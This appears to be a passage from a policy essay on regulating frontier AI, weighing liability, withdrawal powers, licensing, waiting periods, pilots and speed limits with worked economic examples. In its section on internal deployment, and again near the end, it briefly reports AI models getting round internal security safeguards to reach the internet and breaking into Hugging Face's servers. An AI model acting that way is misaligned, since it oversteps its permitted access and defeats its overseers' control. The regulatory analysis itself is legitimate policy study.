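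Nearly all of this concerns ordinary businesses that use AI, so it provides little direct evidence about insurance for a frontier developer. Still, catastrophic harm should be harder to insure than the losses insurers are now excluding, because insurers have no record of past losses to price it from and a single event could hit many policyholders at once. The exclusions may be temporary, since some insurers may prefer to sell AI cover for a higher premium.

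If the law required developers to insure against catastrophe now, they might find no insurer willing to cover them. The requirement would then amount to a ban unless the government provided the insurance. Even if some insurers were willing, a developer could not launch until one agreed to cover it, so this would be a permission-first system in which private insurers grant the permission.

### Withdrawal powers

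An authority can order a firm to withdraw a product even if the firm is bankrupt, so withdrawal doesn't depend on the firm's ability to pay. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; final version 2022) compares withdrawal with liability and with authorisation, the paper's term for a regulator controlling both approval and later withdrawal.

In the model, a firm tests a product at its own expense, and everyone sees the results, which raise or lower the estimated chance that the product is beneficial. The firm abandons the product if the estimate falls far enough and launches it if the estimate rises far enough. Learning continues after the launch, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. Without rules, the firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it launches at once and never withdraws.

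The best tool depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm receives all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm gives it the right incentives, and the regulator doesn't need to approve the product. If much of the benefit goes to others, full liability makes the firm give up too early on products worth testing, because it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Once the benefit to others is large enough, authorisation works better than liability. When it is so large that firms would test too little even without liability, the best policy is to drop liability and make approval easier than it would be if the regulator could also control testing.

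In this model, a large public benefit supports easy approval and protection from lawsuits, which is nearly the opposite of relying on lawsuits without approval. This is a problem for people who want to deploy first, because the size of the public benefit is one of their main arguments. A large benefit doesn't support slow approval either. Henry and colleagues give aircraft as an example of lenient regulation. Under a system that leaves many checks to the industry, the Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, far less than Castro's five to nine years, and two of the planes later crashed.

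One advantage of withdrawal powers is that a firm facing them always finds some testing worthwhile, however expensive the tests are. It also tests more than it would under liability set at a level that would make it withdraw the product at the same point, because it keeps what it earns before the withdrawal. But in the main version of the model, the harm stops when the firm withdraws the product, which is not true of open-weight AI models or of harm that is hard to reverse.

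### Who looks for the harm?

Correcting a product afterwards also requires someone to find out what is wrong with it. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus asked in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026) whether firms would search for harms themselves if the regulator could act only after launch. In their model, a firm divides its resources between building the product and searching for possible harm, so more searching makes success less likely. After launch, the regulator can fine the firm or ban the product if the harm is known. If it isn't, the regulator can investigate, and in some versions of the model it can ban the product without proof.

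Their main result is that the firm does not search when the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently. If the expected harm is smaller than the product's value to society, the product stays on sale while the harm is unknown, and finding the harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the expected harm is larger, an efficient regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is tolerable. The firm might then search to avoid the ban, but the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly take all its profit, so it gains nothing by searching.

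Lawmakers must accept worse decisions from the regulator to make firms search, and this is worthwhile only for dangerous products. In one set of examples, the product is worth 2 to society before counting harm. If the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on the search, but under the best workable rules it spends nothing. If the expected harm is 1.65, the best workable rules let the regulator ban the product without proof and keep fines below the maximum. The firm then spends 38%, close to the ideal 43%.

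Competition makes each firm search less for harm. In another example, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on the search, while two firms in a race whose outcome depends mostly on effort spend nothing on it. If luck plays a large enough part in the race, the chance that at least one of the two firms finds the harm rises slightly above 47.5%.

Figueroa and colleagues find that a firm searches too much when it earns nothing unless it proves its case. They call a regime that puts the whole burden of proof on the firm inefficient, so they are not arguing for drug-style approval. Their model does support a regulator that can act on suspicion after launch when the expected harm is high, which gives up a good part of the permissionless position.

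The model's prediction that firms will not look for faults at all is too strong for AI. Anthropic had outsiders test Fable's safeguards before launch, although no federal statute required it. The model deals with products that nobody can easily change, such as asbestos, whereas the developer of a hosted AI system can retrain it or tighten its filters, and so gains more from finding a fault early. But some evidence supports the prediction. Figueroa and colleagues recall that OpenAI promised its team on long-term risks 20% of the company's computing resources, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team. They also cite a study that found nearly 90% of AI companies do no research on responsible AI. Under California's disclosure law, large developers must at least have something to report, but they can largely decide how hard to look for faults.

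## What is the case for requiring permission first?

Supporters of requiring permission first agree with Ball that nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do. They draw the opposite conclusion because they doubt that anyone can correct the mistake after a dangerous model is released. Anderljung and colleagues gave the founding statement of this view in 2023 and based it on three problems.

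One argument for requiring permission first is what "Frontier AI Regulation" calls the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly, though other researchers dispute this. Nobody can test a model on every possible task, and its abilities can grow after release without any change to its weights. For example, users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

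The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a model from helping people who would misuse it. Some users keep looking for ways around the safeguards, and a harmful request can look just like a harmless one. For example, a propagandist and a company might both ask for persuasive copy.

The proliferation problem is that dangerous capabilities spread. Training a frontier model costs a lot but running one costs little, so far more people could misuse a model than could build it. Rivals also catch up, as DeepMind did when it had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as an important public good, but they compare a dangerous capability to a newly found software flaw, which researchers keep secret until the company has had time to fix it.

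The first of these problems is also an argument against requiring permission, because a regulator's tests will miss unexpected capabilities too. Anderljung and colleagues accept that releasing models to successive groups of users has been a key way of finding out what the models can do. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of a model's abilities. Proliferation is a stronger reason for a veto, because it limits what anyone can do after discovering the danger.

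### Who wants a veto now?

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues did not yet recommend licensing. Amodei has since become a leading advocate of it, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argues that the time for it has come. He thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have required useless paperwork and missed the real risks, which is why Anthropic supported disclosure laws first. He changed his position mainly because of Mythos's skill at finding security flaws.

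He bases his proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A government agency, or a private tester it authorises, would test any AI model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks.

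Amodei (2026) went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which still rejects a halt to AI development but calls for slowing it down. He would now let the government block a frontier model's training and internal use as well as its release, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He argues that voluntary restraint is not enough because a single company that defects can put everyone at risk.

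A company that holds back alone can also lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei calls this a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the law made every American developer wait, none would lose ground to the others, but they could still lose ground to Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. He proposes combining the rules with strict controls on chip exports to China.

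It is less clear whether other companies support requiring permission. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day, proposing shared safety standards for stronger models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A shared standard amounts to a licence only if someone can refuse a model that fails it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

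Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

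### Before training, before internal use or before release

These proposals differ in when the developer must ask permission, and the earliest point is before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers might first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as scientists do for some high-risk biological experiments and companies do for rocket launches. A developer that refused to comply could lose access to advanced chips.

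Before training, there is no model to test. A regulator can check whether the developer guards its weights against theft and has a sensible plan for testing, but it has to guess what the model will be able to do. If capabilities are as unpredictable as Anderljung and colleagues say, those guesses will often be wrong. Requiring approval before training is therefore better at preventing theft and carelessness than at identifying a dangerous model.

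Permission could also be required later, before the developer uses the model for its own work. This matters more now that models help to build their successors. According to ABC News, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security safeguards inside the company and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A licence required only at release would have come too late in this case, as it would have in the attack on Hugging Face.

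Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. annawang (2026) proposes a more detailed scheme in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as to counter another model already doing damage.

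Both are more like waiting periods than licences, because they set how long the developer must wait but not what the tests must show. The wait gives the developer time to find a fault, but to keep a faulty model out of use afterwards, the government would need the separate blocking power that Amodei also wants.

The most familiar form of permission-first regulation is approval before release. In Belfield's version, a regulator that was not satisfied with independent tests could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so a developer would often change a model after a first refusal rather than abandon it.

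### How a veto changes testing

A veto gives a firm a reason to test that does not depend on what it could pay in damages. The $10 billion firm in the earlier example skipped a $50 million test because the threat of a lawsuit made the test worth only $10 million to it. Suppose the same firm expects to earn $2 billion from the product but cannot launch unless it passes the test. It will pay for the test if it has more than a 2.5% chance of passing, since 2.5% of $2 billion is $50 million. This calculation leaves out the size of the possible disaster, which the regulator considers when deciding which tests to require.

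According to Carpenter and Ezell, a firm that needs permission tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would want for itself. The regulator can use the results to write warnings and set better rules for the next product. It can also require further trials after approval.

A veto also affects how firms behave between applications. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable company depends on approvals it has not yet received. A good reputation with the regulator can make approval faster and more likely, and a company that hides a bad result puts its future products at risk. The incentive to protect that reputation should be strong for frontier developers, which release new models every few months, but it would be weak for a developer that planned to publish one open-weight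 model and leave the business.

All this assumes that the regulator can see the tests. In the models that Carpenter and Ezell draw on, every experiment is public. A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs hospitals and patients, but an AI developer can run a test on its own computers and tell nobody. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees partly addresses this problem.

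### When is it better to block than to undo?

A regulator that can order a withdrawal may not need the power to block a release in advance. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, worked out when it needs that power. In their model, nobody knows in advance whether an activity is good or bad for society. If the regulator allows it, everyone learns its value per period, *θ*, during the first period. The regulator can then order the firm to undo the activity at a cost *k*, or let it continue for a second period that counts *n* times as much as the first. Undoing it is worthwhile only if the future harm is greater than the cost, that is, if −*nθ* > *k*.

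If the firm wants to go ahead regardless, the regulator should block the activity in advance only when its expected value is negative and the cost of undoing it is above a certain threshold.

Take a product that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 per period, with *n* = 3. On average it does harm, at −5 per period. If the regulator allows it and undoes it when it turns out bad, the expected total is

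−5 + 3 × ½ × 10 − ½*k* = 10 − ½*k*.

This is positive when *k* is below 20, so the regulator should allow a product it expects to be harmful, because it can learn from the first period and keep the product only if it turns out to be good. If *k* is above 20, the regulator should block the product. If *k* is above 60, the regulator would not undo even a bad product, so allowing it is worth 4 × (−5) = −20.

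Uncertainty alone favours trying the product. If the two possible values are +20 and −30, the average is still −5, but the threshold rises from 20 to 50 because there is more to gain from finding out. People who cite uncertainty as a reason for precaution therefore also need to show that reversal is costly. This is easy to show for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the copies at any price. For a hosted model, it depends on whether the harm stops when the developer switches the model off.

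Advocates of a veto also have to believe that the expected value of release is negative, because otherwise the regulator should never block. A small chance of a large loss can make it negative, as when a 1% chance of losing 2,000 outweighs a 99% chance of gaining 10. But the decision then depends almost entirely on the 1%, which nobody can measure well. The main thing approval regulation adds to the simple model is that test results could improve this estimate before the regulator decides.

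Ottaviani and Wickelgren also find that the threat of later review can discourage a firm from launching something useful, because the regulator might make the firm undo the work. In some cases the regulator does better by promising not to reopen its decision. The threat can also improve a firm's behaviour. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook limited message forwarding on WhatsApp partly to win goodwill from policymakers.

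A firm can protect itself from later regulation by making a merger or release harder to undo. Facebook, for example, began to integrate WhatsApp with its own platform, which would make a break-up harder. An AI developer could do something similar by getting hospitals and banks to depend on a model before anyone found a serious fault. The more a firm can do this, the stronger the case for regulators to decide early.

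### Would licences protect the largest companies?

In 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license large AI developers. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* replied that his company would deal with such an agency more easily than a start-up could, and that investors would avoid firms that might not get a licence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, similarly objected to Amodei's latest plan, calling it regulatory capture and saying the costs would fall hardest on small companies that build models for businesses, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

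Supporters of requiring permission usually reply that a threshold of computing power would exempt small developers. Belfield expects only a few companies to train models above it, each once or twice a year, and expects the paperwork to be a small part of their training budgets. He would raise the threshold over time. If lawmakers forgot to do so, smaller companies would cross it as computing became cheaper. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

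Neither side offers measurements of how licensing affects competition. Carpenter and Ezell note that the drug industry still has many firms after decades of approval regulation, though far fewer compete to treat any one disease. An industry can therefore keep many firms under strict approval, but this example doesn't show how many it would have had otherwise. They also suspect, though nobody has proved it, that approval regulation is easier to run when an industry has few firms. If they are right, a regulator might come to prefer the concentration that critics fear.

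Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his November essay. This fits the suspicion that large developers have little to fear from the rules they ask for, but one day's price change is weak evidence. The objection is plausible but largely untested, and it applies most to companies just above the threshold.

### Too friendly or too cautious?

Critics complain that a captured regulator approves too much because it has come to share the industry's view, while one that fears blame refuses too much. Law & Liberty makes the second complaint and also warns that companies would lobby the agency to suppress competitors. An agency could make both mistakes by being lenient with firms it knows and strict with newcomers.

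Regulators that require permission can be too cautious or too lenient. The case that the FDA is too cautious appears above. Merger control, which also requires permission for large deals, has been too lenient. Ottaviani and Wickelgren quote the head of Britain's competition authority, who said in 2019 that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made over 400 acquisitions in a decade. Authorities had examined only a handful and blocked none.

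Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 shows one way this can happen. The European Commission approved it partly because it believed that matching customers' accounts across the two services would be too difficult. This was untrue, and the Commission later fined Facebook for supplying inaccurate information, although it said that it had also considered the possibility of matching when it approved the deal. The case is better evidence that regulators depend on applicants' knowledge than that they are captured, but the result can be the same. A low number of blocked deals does not prove that regulators are too lenient either, since many of the acquisitions may have been harmless.

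An AI regulator would probably depend on developers in the same way. Law & Liberty doubts that a government could pay enough to attract experts, and Anderljung and colleagues agree that a lack of expertise makes capture more likely. They suggest rotating staff, consulting many interest groups, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. Private testers might be able to pay experts enough, but if developers could choose among them, testers would have a reason to be lenient. So far, there are only arguments about how well any of these measures would work for AI.

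### Who gets the models that nobody else may use?

Ball's fear that a few powerful organisations will keep the best models for themselves is harder to answer from experience. A drug company gains little from holding an unapproved drug, but an AI developer whose model fails a release test can still use it to write software, do research and build the next model. We can therefore learn almost nothing about this danger from licensed medicine, and little more from the limited previews of 2026, because they were too short.

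Advocates can reply that requiring approval need not restrict who uses a model once it is approved, and that developers can also keep their best models private when no permission is required. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that some companies might never release a model and instead use it to develop other products. A rule that covers internal use would at least stop a developer from being the only one to benefit from a model judged too dangerous for everyone else.

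That rule would give the government more power, since officials could decide which companies may train or use the strongest models. Amodei himself warns in his June essay that AI could help a government escape democratic control. His main safeguard is to limit the veto to the four named risks, but agencies that want to use these models would help decide whether a model poses one of them.

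## How much should be released while the harm is still unknown?

Besides approving or refusing a product, a regulator can let a developer release it to a few people, or let it spread slowly, while everyone finds out whether it is dangerous. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first for forests and wild land and more recently for AI. Some recommend waiting, some hurrying and some a small trial. Most of this apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about whether anyone can undo the release and how people find out about the harm.

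### One example in four situations

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology is harmful. In each of two periods, a full release is worth +10 to society if the technology is safe and −60 if it is harmful. Both periods count equally. The expected value of a full release for one period is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3,

so a regulator that would never learn anything more should allow it.

The regulator can allow a full release now, hold everything back until the second period, or allow a pilot with 5% of the users. The table gives the expected total over both periods, assuming the regulator makes the best choice in the second period given what it knows by then.

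| Situation | Full release now | Hold back, then decide | 5% pilot, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can undo the release; waiting or use reveals the harm | 12 | 9 | 9.15 |
| Nobody can undo the release; waiting or use reveals the harm | 6 | 9 | 8.85 |
| Nobody can undo the release; only use reveals the harm | 6 | 3 | 8.85 |
| The same, but even a pilot sets off the whole harm for good | 6 | 3 | −2.55 |

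If the regulator can undo the release, it should release the technology now. It gets 3 in the first period and learns whether the technology is safe. In the second period it keeps the technology if it is safe and withdraws it otherwise, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and brings the total to 12. If it instead waits a period while researchers find out whether the technology is safe, it gets only the 9.

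If nobody can undo the release, the regulator faces the same gamble in both periods, and releasing now is worth 3 + 3 = 6. Waiting for the answer is still worth 9, because it gives up 9 of expected benefits in the first period but avoids an expected harm of 0.1 × 120 = 12 over both periods.

### What waiting is worth

Quasi-option value, often just called option value, is the economists' term for the value of keeping an irreversible choice open while information arrives. Arrow and Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) to analyze the development of natural land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry studied whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. A regulator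 that looked only at the average of 3 per period would compare 6 for releasing now with 3 for releasing later, and would release now.

The information raises the value of waiting from 3 to 9, so the quasi-option value is 6. Releasing now is also worth 6, so the net advantage of waiting is only 3, because waiting gives up the first period's benefits. *Quasi-option value* (1987) warns against confusing the two measures, since quasi-option value is always positive when information arrives by itself, but the net benefit of waiting is not. If the chance of harm were 2%, the information would still add 1.2 to the value of waiting, but waiting would be worth 9.8 and releasing now 17.2. Some writers use "option value" for a different concept from investment theory, which *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes from the environmental one.

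If the chance of harm is *p*, an irreversible release now is worth 20 − 140*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. Waiting is better when *p* is above 1/13, or about 7.7%. Above 1/7, or about 14.3%, a full release loses value on average, so even a regulator that ignored the possibility of learning would refuse it. Option value therefore changes the decision only when *p* is between 7.7% and 14.3%, a narrow range given how poorly anyone can estimate the chance of the worst harms from AI.

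The argument for waiting also depends on eventually learning how harmful the technology is. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the example, waiting without learning is worth 3, half as much as releasing now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is plausible for a forest, whose value to later generations becomes clearer as they grow up, but less obvious for a technology that nobody is using.

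### Learning by waiting or by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) made the same assumption about AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may or may not be coming. If it comes, it damages every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

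Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster and assume that, if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it, so sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch first. Under plausible conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

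The worked example shows why the order matters. Suppose the −60 is an average of two equally large groups of uses, one worth −20 if the technology is harmful and the other −100. If nobody can undo a release, releasing the milder group now is worth 2 × (9 − 2) = 14 at full scale, against 9 for waiting. Releasing the dangerous group now is worth 2 × (9 − 10) = −2, also against 9. Releasing only the milder group gives

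½ × 14 + ½ × 9 = 11.5,

which is better than releasing everything (6) or nothing (9).

Acemoglu and Lensman propose a rule that lets low-damage sectors choose when to adopt the technology and makes the others wait until a set date. They call it a regulatory sandbox, although it limits how the technology may be used and involves no supervised trial. In their model, some rule of this form always improves on no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage. A tax at one rate for all sectors may not lead them to adopt in the right order, because firms respond to the damage they would suffer themselves, which may be small where the damage to society is large.

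More surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. Its potential damage grows along with its abilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In one calculation, a technology that raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year should take about 40 years to reach every sector, while one that raises it to 3.8% should take almost 60.

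These figures are a weak guide to policy. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors can't switch back and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output, but they admit the true values are very uncertain. They also assume that people learn about the harm at the same slow rate however few of them use the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to this last assumption, which he calls "lab learning," and compares it with learning by doing, where the harm shows up only if people use the technology. If the regulator can undo the release, learning by doing is a reason to release sooner. As in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, this can justify releasing even a technology that the regulator expects to be harmful. In the example, a full release is better than none as long as the chance of harm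 is at most 25%.

Gans finds that when a release can't be undone, the chance to learn about the harm moves regulators towards a partial release. An optimist who would otherwise have released everything holds some back, while a pessimist who would have released nothing may release a little to find out how harmful it is.

Gans thinks lab learning works where a product behaves much the same in the lab and in the world, as with drugs or building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but do damage once everyone uses it. Frontier models probably involve both lab learning and learning from real-world use. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill on their own computers, but not what millions of people will try to do with it.

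Gans also suggests investing in ways to limit the harm, such as better cybersecurity, and compares this investment to insurance. In the example, if preparation reduced the loss from 60 to less than 45, releasing now would be better than waiting, even if nobody could undo the release.

### How much does a small pilot reveal?

A pilot is most attractive when nobody can undo a release and only use reveals the harm. Waiting then teaches nothing. A 5% pilot is worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 in the first period. If the technology is safe, the regulator releases it fully in the second period, which adds 9. If it is harmful, the regulator stops it from spreading, but the users in the pilot are stuck with it, which costs 0.1 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.3. The total is

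0.15 + 9 − 0.3 = 8.85,

or about 8.9, almost as good as getting the answer without any release.

This calculation assumes that the pilot is certain to reveal the harm. If it does so only with probability *c*, the regulator sometimes releases a harmful technology fully in the second period, and the pilot is worth

0.15 + 9 − 0.3*c* − 6(1 − *c*) = 3.15 + 5.7*c*.

*c* must be above one half for this to exceed the 6 from releasing everything now. A pilot that will probably miss the harm is worse than no pilot, because it delays the benefits and falsely reassures people.

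Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the technology released. Releasing a share *x* is then worth 3*x* in the first period and 9 − 6(1 − *x*) − 6*x*² in the second, or 3 + 9*x* − 6*x*² in total. A 5% pilot has a 5% chance of revealing the harm and is worth only about 3.4. The best share is 75%, which is worth about 6.4 but is too large to be called a pilot.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use a more flexible formula in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. If *m* people take part in a test and *κ* people would make discovery certain, the chance of discovery is (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *α* is below 1. When *α* is close to zero, a tiny test is almost as likely to lead to discovery as a full release. When *α* is close to 1 and *κ* is the whole population, the formula is nearly the same as Gans's.

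The right size for a pilot depends on how quickly the harm would appear in a small group. A fault that affects most users will appear quickly, but misuse by a few criminals may not appear at all, especially if the developer chooses trusted partners for the pilot, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Such partners can tell the developer a lot about what a model can do, but little about how an attacker would use it.

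### Why not tax the harm?

A regulator could let developers choose the size of the pilot and make them pay for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic.

Suppose the regulator in the example believes that the chance of harm is 10%, but the developer believes it is 1%. The developer receives all the benefits, would pay for all the harm, and has the money to do so. If nobody can undo the release, it expects

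2 × (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 60) = 18.6

from releasing now and only 9.9 from waiting for the answer. It releases, although by the regulator's estimate waiting is worth 3 more. Unlike the firm in the earlier liability example, this one could pay, but it takes the risk because it sincerely expects not to have to.

The regulator could instead tax developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But developers with different beliefs respond differently to the same tax rate, so the regulator would have to adjust the rate to each developer's beliefs to get the size of the pilot right. It can't simply ask developers what they believe, because they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

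Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator allow full release at once if the technology's expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, the regulator tests the technology by limiting the number of users in the first period, then uses what everyone has learned to approve or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. A developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will always want to use the whole allowance.

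Developers in the model sometimes run tests voluntarily, because they suffer some of the harm themselves. But they ignore the harm to others, so they test on too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, many listeners found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Glasswing as an example of this.

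Their result depends on comparing the limit with a tax that charges the same amount for every user. They note that a tax that took all the revenue of any developer with the wrong number of users would work just as well as the limit. A larger problem is that they judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the true chance of harm is 1%, waiting leaves society worse off by 18.6 − 9.9 = 8.7. The model therefore shows how to make developers follow the regulator's judgment, but gives no reason to think that judgment is better than theirs.

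Their treatment of irreversible releases is also less useful than the rest. They conclude that if nobody can undo a release, the regulator should allow technologies whose expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbid all others. They reach this rule by giving the second period no weight, so nothing that people learn later can matter. In the example, the average is +3, so the rule would allow full release, and society would get 6 when it could have had about 9 from waiting or a good pilot. Henry described this mistake in 1974.

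### Free experimentation up to a hard limit

All these calculations assume that the regulator knows how people will learn about the harm. In practice, the regulator rarely knows what, if anything, a developer will discover. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across everything the developer might privately learn.

In one model, a developer advances a technology step by step and can stop but can't go back. Given the same evidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gain. The best rule in the model charges a fixed fee at the start and nothing for further steps, and sets a quota that the developer may not exceed.

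The developer pays nothing for each release step, because a charge could make it stop when the evidence was still good. If the evidence is worrying enough to make the developer stop without a charge, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too.

The quota deals with a mildly optimistic developer. Suppose the developer gains 10 per unit of scale if the technology is safe and loses 10 per unit if it is harmful. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that the technology is safe, it expects to gain 0.2 per unit and wants to grow without limit. Suppose also that if the technology is harmful, other people lose the square of its scale. Society as a whole then expects to lose 47 at a scale of 10 and 4,880 at a scale of 100.

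Without regulation, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, and a tax at a constant rate doesn't reliably prevent this. In the worst case, with no regulation or with a constant-rate tax, the developer sees nothing bad for a long time. It grows a little more confident each month and continues, so it discovers the harm only after the technology has grown very large. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms come as rare disasters. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale can stop the developer in time, and a hard quota is the extreme form of such a tax.

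The drawback of a quota is that it stops a developer with excellent evidence of safety at the same point as one with weak evidence, and in this model the regulator cannot reliably use payments to tell them apart. Koh and Sanguanmoo would let the quota change as the regulator learns. They show that it should depend only on the regulator's own beliefs, so a useful technology can grow only as fast as the regulator comes to understand it. If a government's testers are under a stop-work order, as the American ones reportedly were for much of this spring, the quota does not change.

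Koh and Sanguanmoo see this as a formal argument for regulatory sandboxes. It supports the freedom to experiment inside a sandbox and the firm boundary around it. It offers less support for supervision, because the developer in the model learns in private and nobody watches the trial.

### A speed limit that moves

The quota in the 2024 model depends on how far the technology has gone much more than on calendar time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by using with learning by waiting. At each date the regulator sets a maximum scale based on what it knows by then, and the developer may choose any scale up to that maximum. The regulator finds the maximum by asking how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

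In the example, if waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful and nobody can undo a release, the limit is zero in the first period. It then rises to 100% if the technology is safe and stays at zero if it is not. If only use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and a 5% pilot is sure to find any harm, the limit starts at 5%. It then rises to 100% if the pilot finds no harm and stays at 5% if it does.

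Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guarantee than this one across all the ways the developer might learn and a wide range of its possible preferences. They also prove that society benefits if the developer chooses to expand more slowly than the limit allows. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand, so it would hold back only for a good reason.

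They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. Under the others, a different rule could at some point become better for the time remaining. A developer that foresaw this might expand or hold back just to influence the new rule. The proof assumes that the technology can take only a finite number of sizes, which seems harmless in practice.

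The results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example by fixing the software it could attack. Allowing time for this was apparently part of the official reasoning for keeping Fable offline in June.

Under a speed limit, the developer could expand the release earlier after good test results but would have to wait longer after bad ones, whereas the fixed waiting periods that Amodei and others have proposed would not change with the results. The regulator would need to understand the tests well enough to tell good results from bad ones.

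Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that policy action might still be some distance away. They do not claim that AI needs a speed limit now. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

### When a limit does not help

Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's rules depend on the assumption that harm grows with scale, so that a small release can do only a small amount of damage. Suppose instead that even a 5% pilot sets off the whole harm for good, as it might if the technology could copy itself. The pilot then brings 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 in the first period and 9 in the second if the technology is safe, but an expected harm of 0.1 × 120 = 12 over both periods. It is worth

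0.45 + 9 − 12 = −2.55,

or about −2.6. This is worse than never releasing the technology. It is also much worse than releasing everything now, which is still worth 6, because a full release does the same harm and brings more benefit.

A regulator in this situation should allow either a full release or none. With these numbers, it should allow a full release if the chance of harm is below 1/7, unless someone can find out whether the technology is harmful without releasing it. In that case waiting is worth 9 again, so tests in a sealed laboratory are far more valuable here than a limited release.

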